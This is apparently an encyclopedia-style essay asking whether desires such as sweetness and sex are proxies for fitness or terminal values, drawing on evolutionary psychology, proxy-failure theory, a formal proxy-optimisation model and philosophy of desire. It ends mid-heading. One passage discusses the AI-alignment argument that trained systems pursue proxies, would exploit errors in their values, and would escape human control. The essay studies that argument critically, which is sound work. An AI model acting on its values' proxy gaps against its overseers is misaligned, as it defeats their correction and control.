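# Are human desires proxies for fitness or terminal values?

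## The claim that human desires are proxies for fitness

People like sweet food and want sex. Biologists explain that ancestors with these desires left more descendants, who inherited them. Many writers also call the desires proxies for reproductive fitness, meaning roughly that sweetness and sex stand in for producing offspring, with which they used to go together. Critics reply that people want sweetness and sex for their own sake, not as stand-ins for anything else. The proxy claim draws on evolutionary psychology and is now common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where it bears on what a machine with imperfect values would do.

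Much of the argument relies on two examples. In the first, a woman drinks a diet soda, which she bought because she knew it would taste sweet but have almost no calories. She enjoys the sweetness because the sweetener acts on the same taste receptors as sugar. In the second, a couple who do not want a pregnancy have sex using contraception. They enjoy it, and no pregnancy follows.

On the standard description, evolution "wanted" offspring and installed desires that used to lead to them, but people have now learned to satisfy those desires without having offspring. The blogger dynomight sets out this argument in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. In this account, evolution is an "outer optimizer" that tries to make people maximise reproductive fitness, and people are "inner optimizers" who do what feels good. Evolution fixed what feels good so that fitness would follow. But people do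 not maximise fitness, and birth rates are dropping, so dynomight concludes that evolution failed. Dynomight concedes that "trying" is shorthand for a process in which genes that get into the next generation become more common and have further chances to be copied.

The rival description is that the woman wanted something sweet and got it, and the couple wanted sex without a baby and got that. Under this view, sweetness and sex are terminal values, things they want for their own sake, so there is no gap between proxy and target to exploit. Both sides accept the same facts about receptors, hormones and ancestors, but they disagree about how to describe those facts and what predictions the descriptions justify.

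### Natural selection, inclusive fitness and the ancestral environment

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in inherited traits and those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce. Traits that lead to more descendants become more common. Suppose some foragers carry a gene that makes ripe fruit taste better to them, so they eat more of it in good months and leave 1 per cent more surviving children on average. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The gene then takes about 920 generations to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, or about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. In the two or three generations since the contraceptive pill came on the market, the same advantage would have shifted the ratio by about 3 per cent. Selection of ordinary strength has therefore had almost no time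 to adapt human desires to the pill or diet soda.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, insists that a difference in family size counts as selection only if a difference in design caused it. If lightning kills one forager and misses his neighbour, the neighbour may have more children, but not because of his taste for fruit. For the same reason, Symons treats fitness as a property of a design, measured by the average number of offspring that animals built that way would produce. A couple's own number of children is therefore not their fitness in the biologist's sense, although popular versions of the claim often treat it as such.

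The fuller notion is inclusive fitness, which measures how successfully a genotype is copied, both through its bearer's own offspring and through help to relatives who carry it. A rare gene in a woman has a one-half chance of being in each of her children and a one-quarter chance of being in each of her sister's children. If the gene disposes her to have one fewer child, which enables her sister to raise three more, it loses half a copy on average and gains three quarters, so it spreads. "Offspring" in the standard description is therefore shorthand that also covers nieces, nephews and cousins.

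The ancestral environment is the set of past conditions, which may no longer exist, under which selection favoured a trait. For most human traits, textbooks describe it as the life of hunter-gatherers. Explorations' *Human Behavioral Ecology* (2023), an appendix to an anthropology textbook, describes small communities of relatives without modern medicine or conveniences, and uses this to explain why people today enjoy fat and sugar. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define the ancestral environment more precisely, as a statistical composite of the features that mattered to a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they affected fitness. They deny that it is a place, a habitat or even a period. Each adaptation has its own ancestral environment, and the one for the eye covers a much longer past than the one for language.

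This definition shows what is new in the two cases. In the ancestral environment of the taste for sugar, sweet things reliably contained calories, a regularity that diet soda removes. In the ancestral environment of sexual desire, sex between fertile partners led to pregnancy often enough to matter, and contraception removes that regularity. Much else stays the same in both cases. Symons makes the general point that calling an environment evolutionarily novel means only that at least one relevant feature lies outside its historical range.

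Tooby and Cosmides discuss another example, in which people seem to lose sexual interest in those with whom they spent their first years in close contact. Among foragers, such companions were mostly siblings, so the mechanism prevented inbreeding. When Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together from infancy, the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. They passed over suitable partners, and some may well have had fewer children as a result. Tooby and Cosmides regard that loss as irrelevant to the explanation, which is that the mechanism responded to early companionship as it always had.

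### Why a desire exists and what its bearer wants

The kibbutz case shows that the reason a mechanism exists can differ from what a person wants. The mechanism exists because it prevented inbreeding among our ancestors, but the young people in the kibbutz had no thought of inbreeding and no siblings to avoid in that group. Similarly, the woman has a taste for sweetness because it used to bring in calories, but she plainly does not want calories.

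Everyday explanations are of the second kind. Dynomight observes that if someone asks a friend why she bought a grapefruit or started a weekly board-game night, she will mention hunger or fun, not the number of her genes in future generations. The philosopher David Buller, in a passage quoted in *Response to Buller*, argues that evolutionary psychology is not a source of insight into latent motives. On this view, the evolutionary answer is not her real motive, hidden beneath the one she gives. Buller leaves room for hidden motives of other kinds, but one cannot infer them from the fact that a trait once helped its bearers to reproduce.

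Tooby and Cosmides argue that writers mistake "evolution's goal" for the organism's goal because selection resembles goal-seeking. Some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals: they represent a state of the world and adjust behaviour until it comes about. Selection also involves feedback, and its results look like the results of goal-seeking, so writers confuse the two levels. Tooby and Cosmides accept goal language as a metaphor, which physicists use harmlessly when they talk about what a muon "wants" to do. They object when people forget that it is a metaphor.

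### From adaptation-executers to a thousand shards of desire

These distinctions came out of a dispute among scientists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the modern field to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined the anthropologist Donald Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their opponents were other Darwinians, who studied whether people's present behaviour maximised their reproductive success. One of them, Robin Dunbar, had suggested that social behaviour varies within a species because a single underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", produces different results in different circumstances.

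Against this, Tooby and Cosmides argued that past selection built mechanisms that, together with present circumstances, cause present behaviour. An organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Where the behaviour still promotes fitness, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant ways. Their later summary, that individual organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers, has outlasted the original dispute.

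In a paper of the same year, Symons disputes the expectation that people will maximise offspring at all. He argues that a brain containing only Dunbar's rule would be like a chess program whose only instruction was "win", because the rule specifies a result but no way of reaching it. He also observes that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families, and they choose not to copy them.

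He also cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both of which had arrived recently. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up poorer, and poorer men were less likely to marry. Symons sees no reason to expect a hidden benefit of smoking, which a researcher who expects behaviour to maximise fitness would have to look for. The drugs act on brain chemistry that evolved without them, and he would study them for what they reveal about that chemistry, just as he thinks fast food may reveal more about human appetite than foragers' diets do.

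Symons's opponents could make a more modest claim, which he quotes from Richard Alexander, that culture follows the interests of the genes more closely than one might have imagined, though not precisely. They could also defend maximising by replying that two well-provided children may leave more grandchildren than six poor ones. Symons gives no figures against that reply, but his argument about the chess program does not depend on family size, and it is enough to show that a bare instruction to maximise fitness could not be running human behaviour. He also grants that people since the invention of farming cannot have been behaving too badly by the standard of fitness, given how many of them there are.

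Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought these ideas to a different readership in two blog posts, dated 11 and 13 November 2007 on GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. The first uses the formula as its title, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, and applies it to taste. Yudkowsky writes that someone deliberately pursuing inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless starving. People eat cookies because their taste buds fit a world in which calories were scarce. *Adaptation Executors*, a short LessWrong reference page, argues that if taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which does not happen.

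Yudkowsky's example in that post is a scoop of ice cream, which he calls a superstimulus, an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than any food a forager could find. The two running cases, diet soda and condoms, fit the term less well. Diet soda may taste sweeter than wild fruit, but its distinctive feature is the missing calories. A condom prevents pregnancy without intensifying any stimulus.

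In *Thou Art Godshatter* (13 November 2007), Yudkowsky asks why humans do not simply want inclusive fitness. He points out that nobody had the concept before the twentieth century, so nobody could have pursued it as such. Animals instead had reward signals for things like eating and sex, which correlated with later reproduction and followed behaviour closely enough for an animal to learn from them. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards. Yudkowsky summarises the result as "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire."

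That sentence supports the standard description, since it begins with a single goal, and elsewhere in the post Yudkowsky calls evolution "obsessed" with inclusive fitness. But a few lines after that sentence he writes that people now seek chocolate, Bach and sex with birth control "whether or not they enhance reproduction", and he is glad of it. This is the rival description, or very close to it. He can include both without contradiction because the thesis that runs from Tooby and Cosmides to Yudkowsky is only that people do not aim at fitness. The standard description depends on this thesis because people who aimed at fitness would not have drifted away from it. The rival description also depends on it, because otherwise the couple's desire for sex might be a means to offspring. Quoting the formula about adaptation-executers therefore doesn't show which description is right.

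Symons writes that fitness maximising is found "neither in the design nor in the designer", so there is no "fitness-maximizing track" for behaviour to leave. Read strictly, this counts against the standard description, in which diet soda frustrates what evolution wanted, because it implies that evolution wanted nothing. A defender of that description can still agree with dynomight that "wanted" was only ever shorthand for a pattern in which genes spread.

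### Why AI researchers care about the wording

Humans are AI researchers' standard example of a mind produced by an optimising process. Developers train a system by adjusting it towards whatever scores well, much as selection retained whatever reproduced, and the system may come to pursue something that merely accompanied a good score. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, build on this comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that by default humanity loses control of any superhuman AI it builds. In his review of the book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases the relevant step as saying that it would have been very hard to predict from selection that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception,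 and that training is no better a guide to what an AI will want later. The step, as he gives it, concerns prediction and does not need the word "proxy". The further claim that an AI would exploit the errors in its own approximate values, as people supposedly exploit theirs, does need it. If the couple using contraception are only pursuing what they value, they are not an example of an agent exploiting such errors, and the claim needs other support.

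The biology leaves open three questions that bear on the choice between the descriptions. The first is what must be true of one thing for it to be a proxy for another. Correlation alone seems insufficient, because sweetness correlates with the colour of fruit as well as its ripeness, and nobody calls the taste for sugar a proxy for redness. The second is whether natural selection has a target in the required sense, given that nothing in the process wants anything. The third is whether a different verdict on the couple would change any prediction about what they will do next, or about what a machine will do.

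## What makes one thing a proxy for another

One thing is usually a proxy for another because someone who cares about the second cannot easily measure or pursue it, and so measures or pursues the first instead. Correlation alone is not enough. There is no such person when sweetness is called a proxy for calories, so the word must mean something different there.

### Three senses of "proxy"

A man who wants to be healthy cannot measure his health directly, so he counts his steps. The philosopher Sven Neth gives this example in *Against Proxy Optimization*, along with citation counts as a proxy for good research and gross domestic product as a proxy for welfare. The step count stands in for something the man himself cares about, so if a doctor tells him that the walking is ruining his knee, he has a reason of his own to ignore the counter. If he keeps walking to reach 10,000 steps anyway, he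 either is making a mistake or has begun to want the number itself.

A proxy can also be an incentive measure, which one party uses to reward another. For example, a school authority that wants children to be well educated may reward teachers for their students' test scores. The target, a good education, is the authority's goal. Many teachers share that goal, but the scheme doesn't require them to, and a teacher who raises scores by drilling her class on old exam papers still earns the reward.

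John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe a more extreme case. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, offered a reward for every dead rat and later one cent for every tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. The scheme failed only by the officials' goals, since the residents wanted the money and got it.

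In a third sense, sweetness is a proxy for calories because the two went together in the past and calories helped our ancestors reproduce. Those ancestors didn't have to care about calories or know what they were, so nobody has a target in this sense, unless natural selection itself can have one. Sweetness also went with the redness of ripe fruit, but calories explain why a taste for sweetness spread, and redness doesn't. The taste would still have fed people and spread if ripe fruit had always been green, but it would have lost the advantage that explains its spread if sweet fruit had contained no calories.

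The word "exploit" fits incentive measures best, though it is also applied to desires. Hanoi residents who farmed rats for a bounty exploited the scheme because officials had set it up for a purpose that the farming defeated. The standard description of diet soda compares evolution to the officials and the drinker to a rat farmer. But if sweetness is only a past correlate of calories, nobody set it up for a purpose that the drinker could defeat.

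Sweetness is also not the drinker's own proxy for calories. She already knows the soda lacks them, so the sweetener hasn't fooled her. That knowledge gives her no reason to put the soda down, whereas the walker might put away his step counter if he learned that it didn't track what he cared about.

### Regulators, goals, agents and proxies

John and colleagues try to cover all such cases with one vocabulary. A regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal state by giving feedback to agents. An agent is whatever the regulator acts on, such as a person, a process or a pattern of brain activity. The regulator bases its feedback on a proxy, which is an output or property of each agent that it uses to approximate the goal. Feedback can be payment, or it can be selection, in which some agents persist or multiply and others do not. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be conscious.

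| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |
| Schooling | Government and funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers and schools | Test scores |
| Mate choice | Peahens | High-quality offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Addiction | The brain's system for prioritising behaviour | The organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing | Neural representations of actions and stimuli | Dopamine signals and the strength of connections between neurons |
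| Evolution | Natural selection | Passing on genetic material | Living creatures | Escaping predators, finding food, attracting mates |

They argue that regulators can rarely do without proxies. Nobody could run a continuous census of Hanoi's rats, and no official could have foreseen every way of producing a tail. A regulator that has to choose consistently between options also needs a single scale to rank them.

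A proxy is under pressure to diverge from its goal when two conditions hold. First, the feedback must affect the agents, so that they produce more of the proxy or those that produce more of it multiply. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do nothing for the goal. Killing a rat yielded a tail and reduced the population, whereas farming rats yielded tails without reducing it. John and colleagues suspect that actions that raise only the proxy often take less effort, which is why agents tend to find them. They call the resulting divergence "proxy failure", whether it is partial or total. The pressure does not always lead to failure. A company whose departments chase useless indicators may go bankrupt, and that threat gives its managers a reason to fix the indicators.

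They treat dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, as one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action. Possible actions compete for limited attention, time and energy. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the connections associated with the actions that led to those rewards, so those actions compete better later. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly. The brain then overvalues the drug and everything connected with it. Its overall sensitivity to dopamine also falls, so the user needs larger doses and other activities lose their appeal.

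John and colleagues write that this account works whether the goal is fitness, utility or wellbeing. The mechanism is the same in each case, but whether something has gone wrong depends on the goal. A man who loses his friends and health to a drug has usually lost things he wanted, so by his own standards something has gone wrong. Measured by fitness, an addict with six surviving children has done well, and a contented monk may have done badly. Dopamine resembles a stand-in for something the man cares about if the goal is his wellbeing, but if the goal is his fitness, it is a past correlate of something he may not care about at all.

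John and colleagues also acknowledge a dispute over whether addicts have failed by their own standards. The economists Becker and Murphy argued in 1988 that taking a drug reflects an addict's preferences by definition, because he takes it. John and colleagues object that this argument simply assumes addicts cannot fail by their own standards. Their own account requires a goal that someone can identify separately from what the addict does.

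For evolution, they place natural selection at the top of a hierarchy, where it regulates all living creatures by how well those creatures pass on genetic material. Creatures pursue that goal through simpler tasks such as finding food, and those tasks have become goals with proxies of their own. This is a more careful version of the standard description, but it doesn't fit their definitions well. They define a proxy as the thing that determines the regulator's feedback. Natural selection does not favour a creature for finding food if the food makes no difference to how many copies of its genes survive. The feedback for eating comes from the brain's reward system.

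Braganza, one of the same authors, assigns the roles differently in an earlier version of the theory, *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022). The paper studies competition in institutions such as science and markets. Research practices spread if they produce many publications, because successful scientists train the next generation. Braganza equates the proxy, a summary of what succeeds in the competition, with fitness in this cultural sense. The goal is whatever society maintains the competition for, such as true and relevant research. In the later version, reproductive success is the goal.

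The two accounts concern different processes, so they do not contradict each other. But they show that selection alone does not determine whether success in it counts as the proxy or the goal. In science, true research is the goal because people want it. Braganza points out that stating Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, requires first positing a goal. He also finds it plausible that selection operates regardless of any such goal.

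John and colleagues apply their vocabulary to sweeteners. Taste receptors on the tongue bind sugar molecules, and the brain uses the resulting signal to estimate how nutritious a food is. Aspartame, an artificial sweetener, binds to the same receptors and is about 200 times as sweet as ordinary sugar. Relative to the goal of finding energy-rich food, the proxy has failed. But consumers choose aspartame because it provides sweetness without the calories, so John and colleagues prefer to call the case "proxy appropriation", in which a failure at a lower level serves a higher-level goal, here the consumer's.

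Their analysis therefore supports both descriptions of the diet soda, each relative to a different goal. They conclude that nobody can call something proxy failure without first attributing a specific goal to the system. Elsewhere they write that reducing human goals to biological fitness seems "neither accurate nor desirable".

### Pernu's objection and the reply on teleonomy

One of the twenty commentaries published with the article, by Pernu, criticizes this vocabulary. By John and colleagues' account of the objection, they claim to have found a general mechanism that operates without human intentions, yet they describe it in terms of goals and agents, which are terms for describing people. Pernu considers this misleading and proposes using the language of adaptive control theory instead, the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that adjust to changing or uncertain conditions.

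Pernu also argues that failure depends on the point of view. Failure implies a gap between what happened and what somebody wanted, so a claim of failure is incomplete until one knows whose wants count. For example, addiction looks like a failure from the standpoint of the whole person and her long-term plans but is a success from the standpoint of the dopamine system. Pernu suggests judging such cases from the standpoint of the more encompassing system, here the person.

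John and colleagues defend their language by appealing to teleonomy, a term from biology for goal-like organisation that needs no designer or conscious purpose. A peahen may choose mates as if to maximise the quality of her offspring without ever representing that aim. Biologists still describe her as having the goal, here called an as-if goal, because this explains her behaviour efficiently. John and colleagues admit that words such as "goal" and "hack" are often metaphors outside human affairs, but say that avoiding them would make the discussion needlessly laborious. They also doubt that control theory would avoid the problem, because a controller has a target state, which they regard as a goal under another name.

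They mostly agree with Pernu about viewpoint. In their reply, they write that proxy failure always depends on the choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that one can always find some goal relative to which a system has not failed. But they reject the rule that the more encompassing system's goal should take priority. A market is more encompassing than its customers, and it may behave as if it aimed at maximum output. They think the customers' goals should arguably take priority over the market's when a company makes money by getting people addicted to its product.

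Their exchange with another commentator, Nonacs, shows that whether a proxy has failed can depend on the choice of goal. Suppose peahens prefer long tails that no longer indicate a healthy father. If a hen's as-if goal is healthy offspring, the tail has failed as a proxy. Nonacs replies that her true goal is successful offspring, and a son who inherits a long tail will himself attract mates, so the proxy has not failed. John and colleagues call this view valid but still ask whether the tail indicates anything about a male beyond his appeal to hens. They imagine a second island where predators catch the males with the longest tails, so that peafowl there waste less energy on display and have higher average fitness.

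The reply successfully defends the vocabulary. Biologists can use as-if goals without believing anything in nature has a purpose, and some as-if goals are better than others because they predict more. For example, if hens behave as if they wanted healthy offspring, their preference for long tails should weaken over the generations once long tails stop indicating health, but it may persist if they behave as if they wanted attractive sons.

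The defence gives less support to the claim that human desires have failed as proxies for fitness. That claim combines the fact that sex now leads to fewer births than it used to with a choice to treat births as the goal. Even if that choice helped to predict the course of evolution, it would not show that low birth rates are a loss to anyone. John and colleagues also distinguish as-if goals from the goals people actually have. They argue that people can examine their own aims and form new ones that have little to do with survival. For example, money began as a means to other things, and many people now pursue it as an end.

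### The model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Neth takes the term "proxy failure" from John and colleagues but uses it more narrowly, for cases in which maximising a proxy eventually makes the target worse. This is a stronger claim than saying that the proxy and target have diverged. To find out when such failure happens, he analyses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They had in mind a designer who cannot write down everything she values and so gives an AI system a simpler objective, but the model is general.

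In the model, a state of the world is a list of n numbers, called features, each with a lowest permitted value. True utility, u, depends on all n features. Proxy utility, û, depends on only some of them, and the rest are called "unmentioned". Resources are limited, so a cost function determines which states are feasible. Increasing any feature increases the cost, and increasing any feature that û includes increases û. Optimisation is a sequence of feasible states that approaches a feasible state that maximises û.

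Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is u = x + y. The feasible states are those where neither feature is below zero and 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the 20 as the one before. The best feasible state splits the 20 equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and u ≈ 6.64. Suppose that nobody can measure beauty, and the optimiser uses the proxy û = x. The largest possible x requires y = 0. Since 2^0 = 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, so x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, and u is also about 4.25.

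If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25. The model leaves the route open. One possibility is to raise x alone until the budget runs out, and then to give up beauty for happiness:

| State (x, y) | Cost, 2^x + 2^y | Proxy û | True utility u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 20 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
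| (4.25, 0) | 20 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

On this route, u rises with the proxy at first. After that, the loss in y outweighs each gain in x. The last quarter of a unit of happiness comes with a loss of two units of beauty. But on a straight line from (3, 3) to the final state, u falls from the first step.

The result is different if the proxy and the budget stay the same but the world starts at (2, 2), where u is 4. The optimiser ends in the same corner, with u at about 4.25, so the world is slightly better than it was.

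#### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation sequence converges to a feasible state, every unmentioned feature has its lowest permitted value there. If an unmentioned feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing û, which does not depend on it, and use the freed budget to increase a feature that û does include. That would raise û, so the state could not have been the maximum. At (4, 2), for example, lowering y to 1.9 frees about 0.27 of the budget, enough to raise x to about 4.02. This raises the proxy but lowers true utility by about 0.08.

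This theorem alone does not show that maximising a proxy is harmful. Neth gives a case where the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can be negative, maximising the proxy drives x to zero, but it also maximises true utility, because a unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the budget. An argument against proxies needs a further condition under which it is bad to drive the features the proxy omits to their minimum.

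#### From Compactness to Balance

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and satisfy the cost limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lower bounds. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction must eventually exceed the cost limit or drop below the chosen level of utility. They prove that Compactness holds if and only if, for any proxy and any level of utility, however low, the proxy omits some feature whose lower bound can be set low enough that optimisation eventually pushes true utility to that level or below. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the optimiser would finish with x at about 4.32 and u at about −5.68.

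Neth objects that Compactness is too weak to explain proxy failure. It guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. The happiness and beauty example satisfies the condition, yet optimising from (2, 2) leaves the world better off, because beauty cannot fall below zero.

Neth also objects that Compactness is too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a minimum. If u can never fall below some value, the set of states with at least that utility contains every state, including those with features as low as one likes, so it is unbounded. But proxies can do harm even where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with a function that squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness then fails, although the optimiser still ends in the same corner and the best state is unchanged.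 The objection matters for evolution in particular because nobody can have fewer than zero offspring, so Compactness could not hold if u were a count of offspring.

Neth's first replacement, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one unmentioned feature be above its minimum in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Combined with the theorem, this implies that no state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility. The example satisfies Minimal Balance, since the best state has y at about 3.32. But this shows only that maximising the proxy falls short of the best possible state, and the result may still be better than the present.

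Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the theorem, it implies that optimisation eventually leaves the world worse than it began. When beauty is zero, u can be at most about 4.25, so a world that starts at (3, 3), with a u of 6, satisfies Actual Balance, but one that starts at (2, 2) does not. Neth considers the condition plausible wherever the present state is fairly well-rounded. For example, a department that publishes papers of some significance would do worse if their significance fell to nothing, however many it published.

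He measures the damage in two ways. The ideal loss, about 2.40 here, is the best achievable u minus the u that results from maximising the proxy. The actual loss is the starting u minus the resulting u, which is about 1.75 from (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find and maximise true utility instead of the proxy.

Neth also admits that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm arrives. He says they fit best where the proxy leaves out part of what matters, as happiness leaves out beauty. Sweetness is instead what he calls a correlated proxy, a separate feature that used to accompany calories. The theorem still applies if u depends on one feature and û on another, but the correlation would have to come from a theory of probability that he does not develop.

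The model's mechanism also differs from what happens with diet soda. In the model, the optimiser shrinks the unmentioned feature to use its share of the budget elsewhere, whereas diet soda lacks calories because its buyers do not want them.

#### Whose utility is u?

The mathematics takes u as given. Neth writes that u can represent moral, aesthetic, prudential or other value, and that it does not matter which for his purposes. His conditions do not require precise quantities. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance needs only a best state. But somebody has to supply the ranking, and the proofs do not identify who.

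This matters for Neth's remedies. His most modest suggestion is to maximise the proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better proxy. He concedes that people often cannot tell whether true utility is falling. The remedy also assumes that someone wants to keep it from falling. The walker with the bad knee can follow this advice, and the officials in Hanoi could have, but it is hard to see who could follow it when the target is calories.

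The theorem applies whichever quantity we label the proxy. Let x be sexual pleasure and y the number of children, with the same budget as before. If u = y and û = x, the theorem shows that maximising pleasure drives the number of children to zero. If we swap the labels, the same proof shows that maximising the number of children drives pleasure to zero. A biologist might choose the first assignment, and the couple using contraception would choose the second if they want pleasure.

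## What makes a desire a terminal value

What a person wants is a fact about her that can't be derived from a theorem about proxies. A fairly simple test of whether she wants something for its own sake is to ask if she would still want it after learning that it no longer leads to anything else she wants. If she would, it is a terminal value for her. If she would lose interest, she wanted it only as a means, and its value was instrumental. For example, a commuter who wants a bus pass stops wanting one when the route closes.

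### How the test works

The test relies on how people come to want one thing as a means to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a process, often unconscious, in which someone who wants one thing comes to believe that another would help bring it about, and so comes to want that too. The more useful it seems, the more she wants it. If she stops believing that it helps, the desire should fade, at least if she is rational. This may take a while. People flick light switches during power cuts, for example. The test is therefore based on what she would want once her change of belief had sunk in.

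Many desires are partly for the thing itself and partly for what it brings. The encyclopedia describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, but also because he would lose sleep otherwise. If a good sleeping pill removed the second reason, he would still want the child to do well, which is enough to make the child's welfare a terminal value for him.

An instance of something is different from a means to it. Someone who wants to be civil may want to keep herself from yelling at a drunk outside her window. Keeping quiet is a way of being civil, rather than something that produces civility later. Similarly, a woman may want a particular can of diet soda because drinking it is a way of tasting something sweet. She would lose interest in the can if she learned it contained plain water, but that would not make sweetness a means to anything.

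People can desire something as an end even when the desire has an outside cause. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), Korsgaard argues that philosophers often confuse the contrast between ends and means with the contrast between unconditional and conditional value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), call something finally valuable if it is valuable as an end, and intrinsically valuable if its value depends only on its internal properties. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring as an end, although an identical ring from a shop would mean nothing to her. Similarly, sweetness can be an end for the soda drinker even though its appeal depends on her human taste receptors.

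Philosophers disagree about what wanting is, and so about what it would mean to "still want" something. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Others define desire by the pleasure one is disposed to take in the thing. In *Three Faces of Desire*, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder connects desire with action, pleasure and reward, but takes reward to be essential, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On his theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process. This implies that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, which many people find hard to accept. On all three theories, though, the soda drinker wants the soda, because she goes out to buy it, enjoys it, and presumably learns from its sweetness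 which brands to buy again.

### Sex without pregnancy and sweetness without calories

Contraception and sweeteners suit the test because the people who use them know which consequence is missing. A couple using contraception know that sex tonight will not lead to a pregnancy. They still want to have sex, so they do not want it as a means to children.

This does not yet make sex a terminal value for them. Sex may also lead to closeness, reassurance or a partner's good mood, and the test requires us to imagine removing each of these. Some people would still want sex, but a man who sleeps with his wife only to keep the peace would not, so for him it is instrumental. A couple can also have both kinds of desire. If they are trying for a baby, they may schedule sex using a fertility calendar. If a doctor then told them they could not conceive, they would presumably stop using the calendar but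 continue to have sex.

The soda drinker wants sweetness even though she knows that no calories will follow. She wants to avoid calories only to keep her weight down, and if they stopped affecting her weight, she might well go back to sugar. Sweetness therefore looks like a terminal value for her, while avoiding calories is instrumental.

### Soares's replacement offer

Nate Soares applies a similar test to fitness. Suppose someone offers to kill you now and turn your atoms into an entity that will do everything those atoms can do to maximise the inclusive fitness of your genes. Someone who wanted only inclusive fitness could hardly imagine a better offer. Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent.

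People might refuse simply because they do not want to die. Soares says he would eagerly accept the same offer if the replacement pursued what he would want after learning and reflecting more. But one of his reasons is that he would expect it to bring him back before long, so comparing the two offers does not fully show whether people refuse because they do not care about fitness or because they want to go on living.

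Another of Soares's offers avoids the problem. An engineer offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves its original functions, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, and does so better than your evolved feelings. If you worry that potential mates prefer people who enjoy art, the engineer will also make you just attractive enough to compensate. You would survive, and your fitness would rise. Soares would still refuse, and anyone else who would refuse is not treating the enjoyment of beauty as a means to fitness.

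Soares acknowledges the counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would probably have found it already. This may show that human desires once served fitness about as well as any similar set of desires could, but it does not show that anyone wants fitness.

Refusing to be replaced shows only that fitness does not outweigh everything else a person wants. She might still give it some weight for its own sake. To test this, Soares asks parents to imagine their children moving into silicon and leaving their genomes behind. A parent who valued genetic copies for their own sake would feel a serious loss, even if the children were happy. Soares expects parents to go on loving them. In *Against Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker mentions two possible exceptions, a fertility doctor who secretly inseminated patients with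 his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners. He considers them oddities and says that otherwise no human or animal strives to spread its genes.

Refusing the offer also doesn't show which desires are terminal. A person may refuse because she loves her children, because she wants to finish a novel or because she cares only about pleasure. In each case, a future devoted to her genes omits what she wants. Finding out whether she wants sex or sweetness for its own sake requires asking about those desires directly.

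### Wanting a cookie and wishing not to

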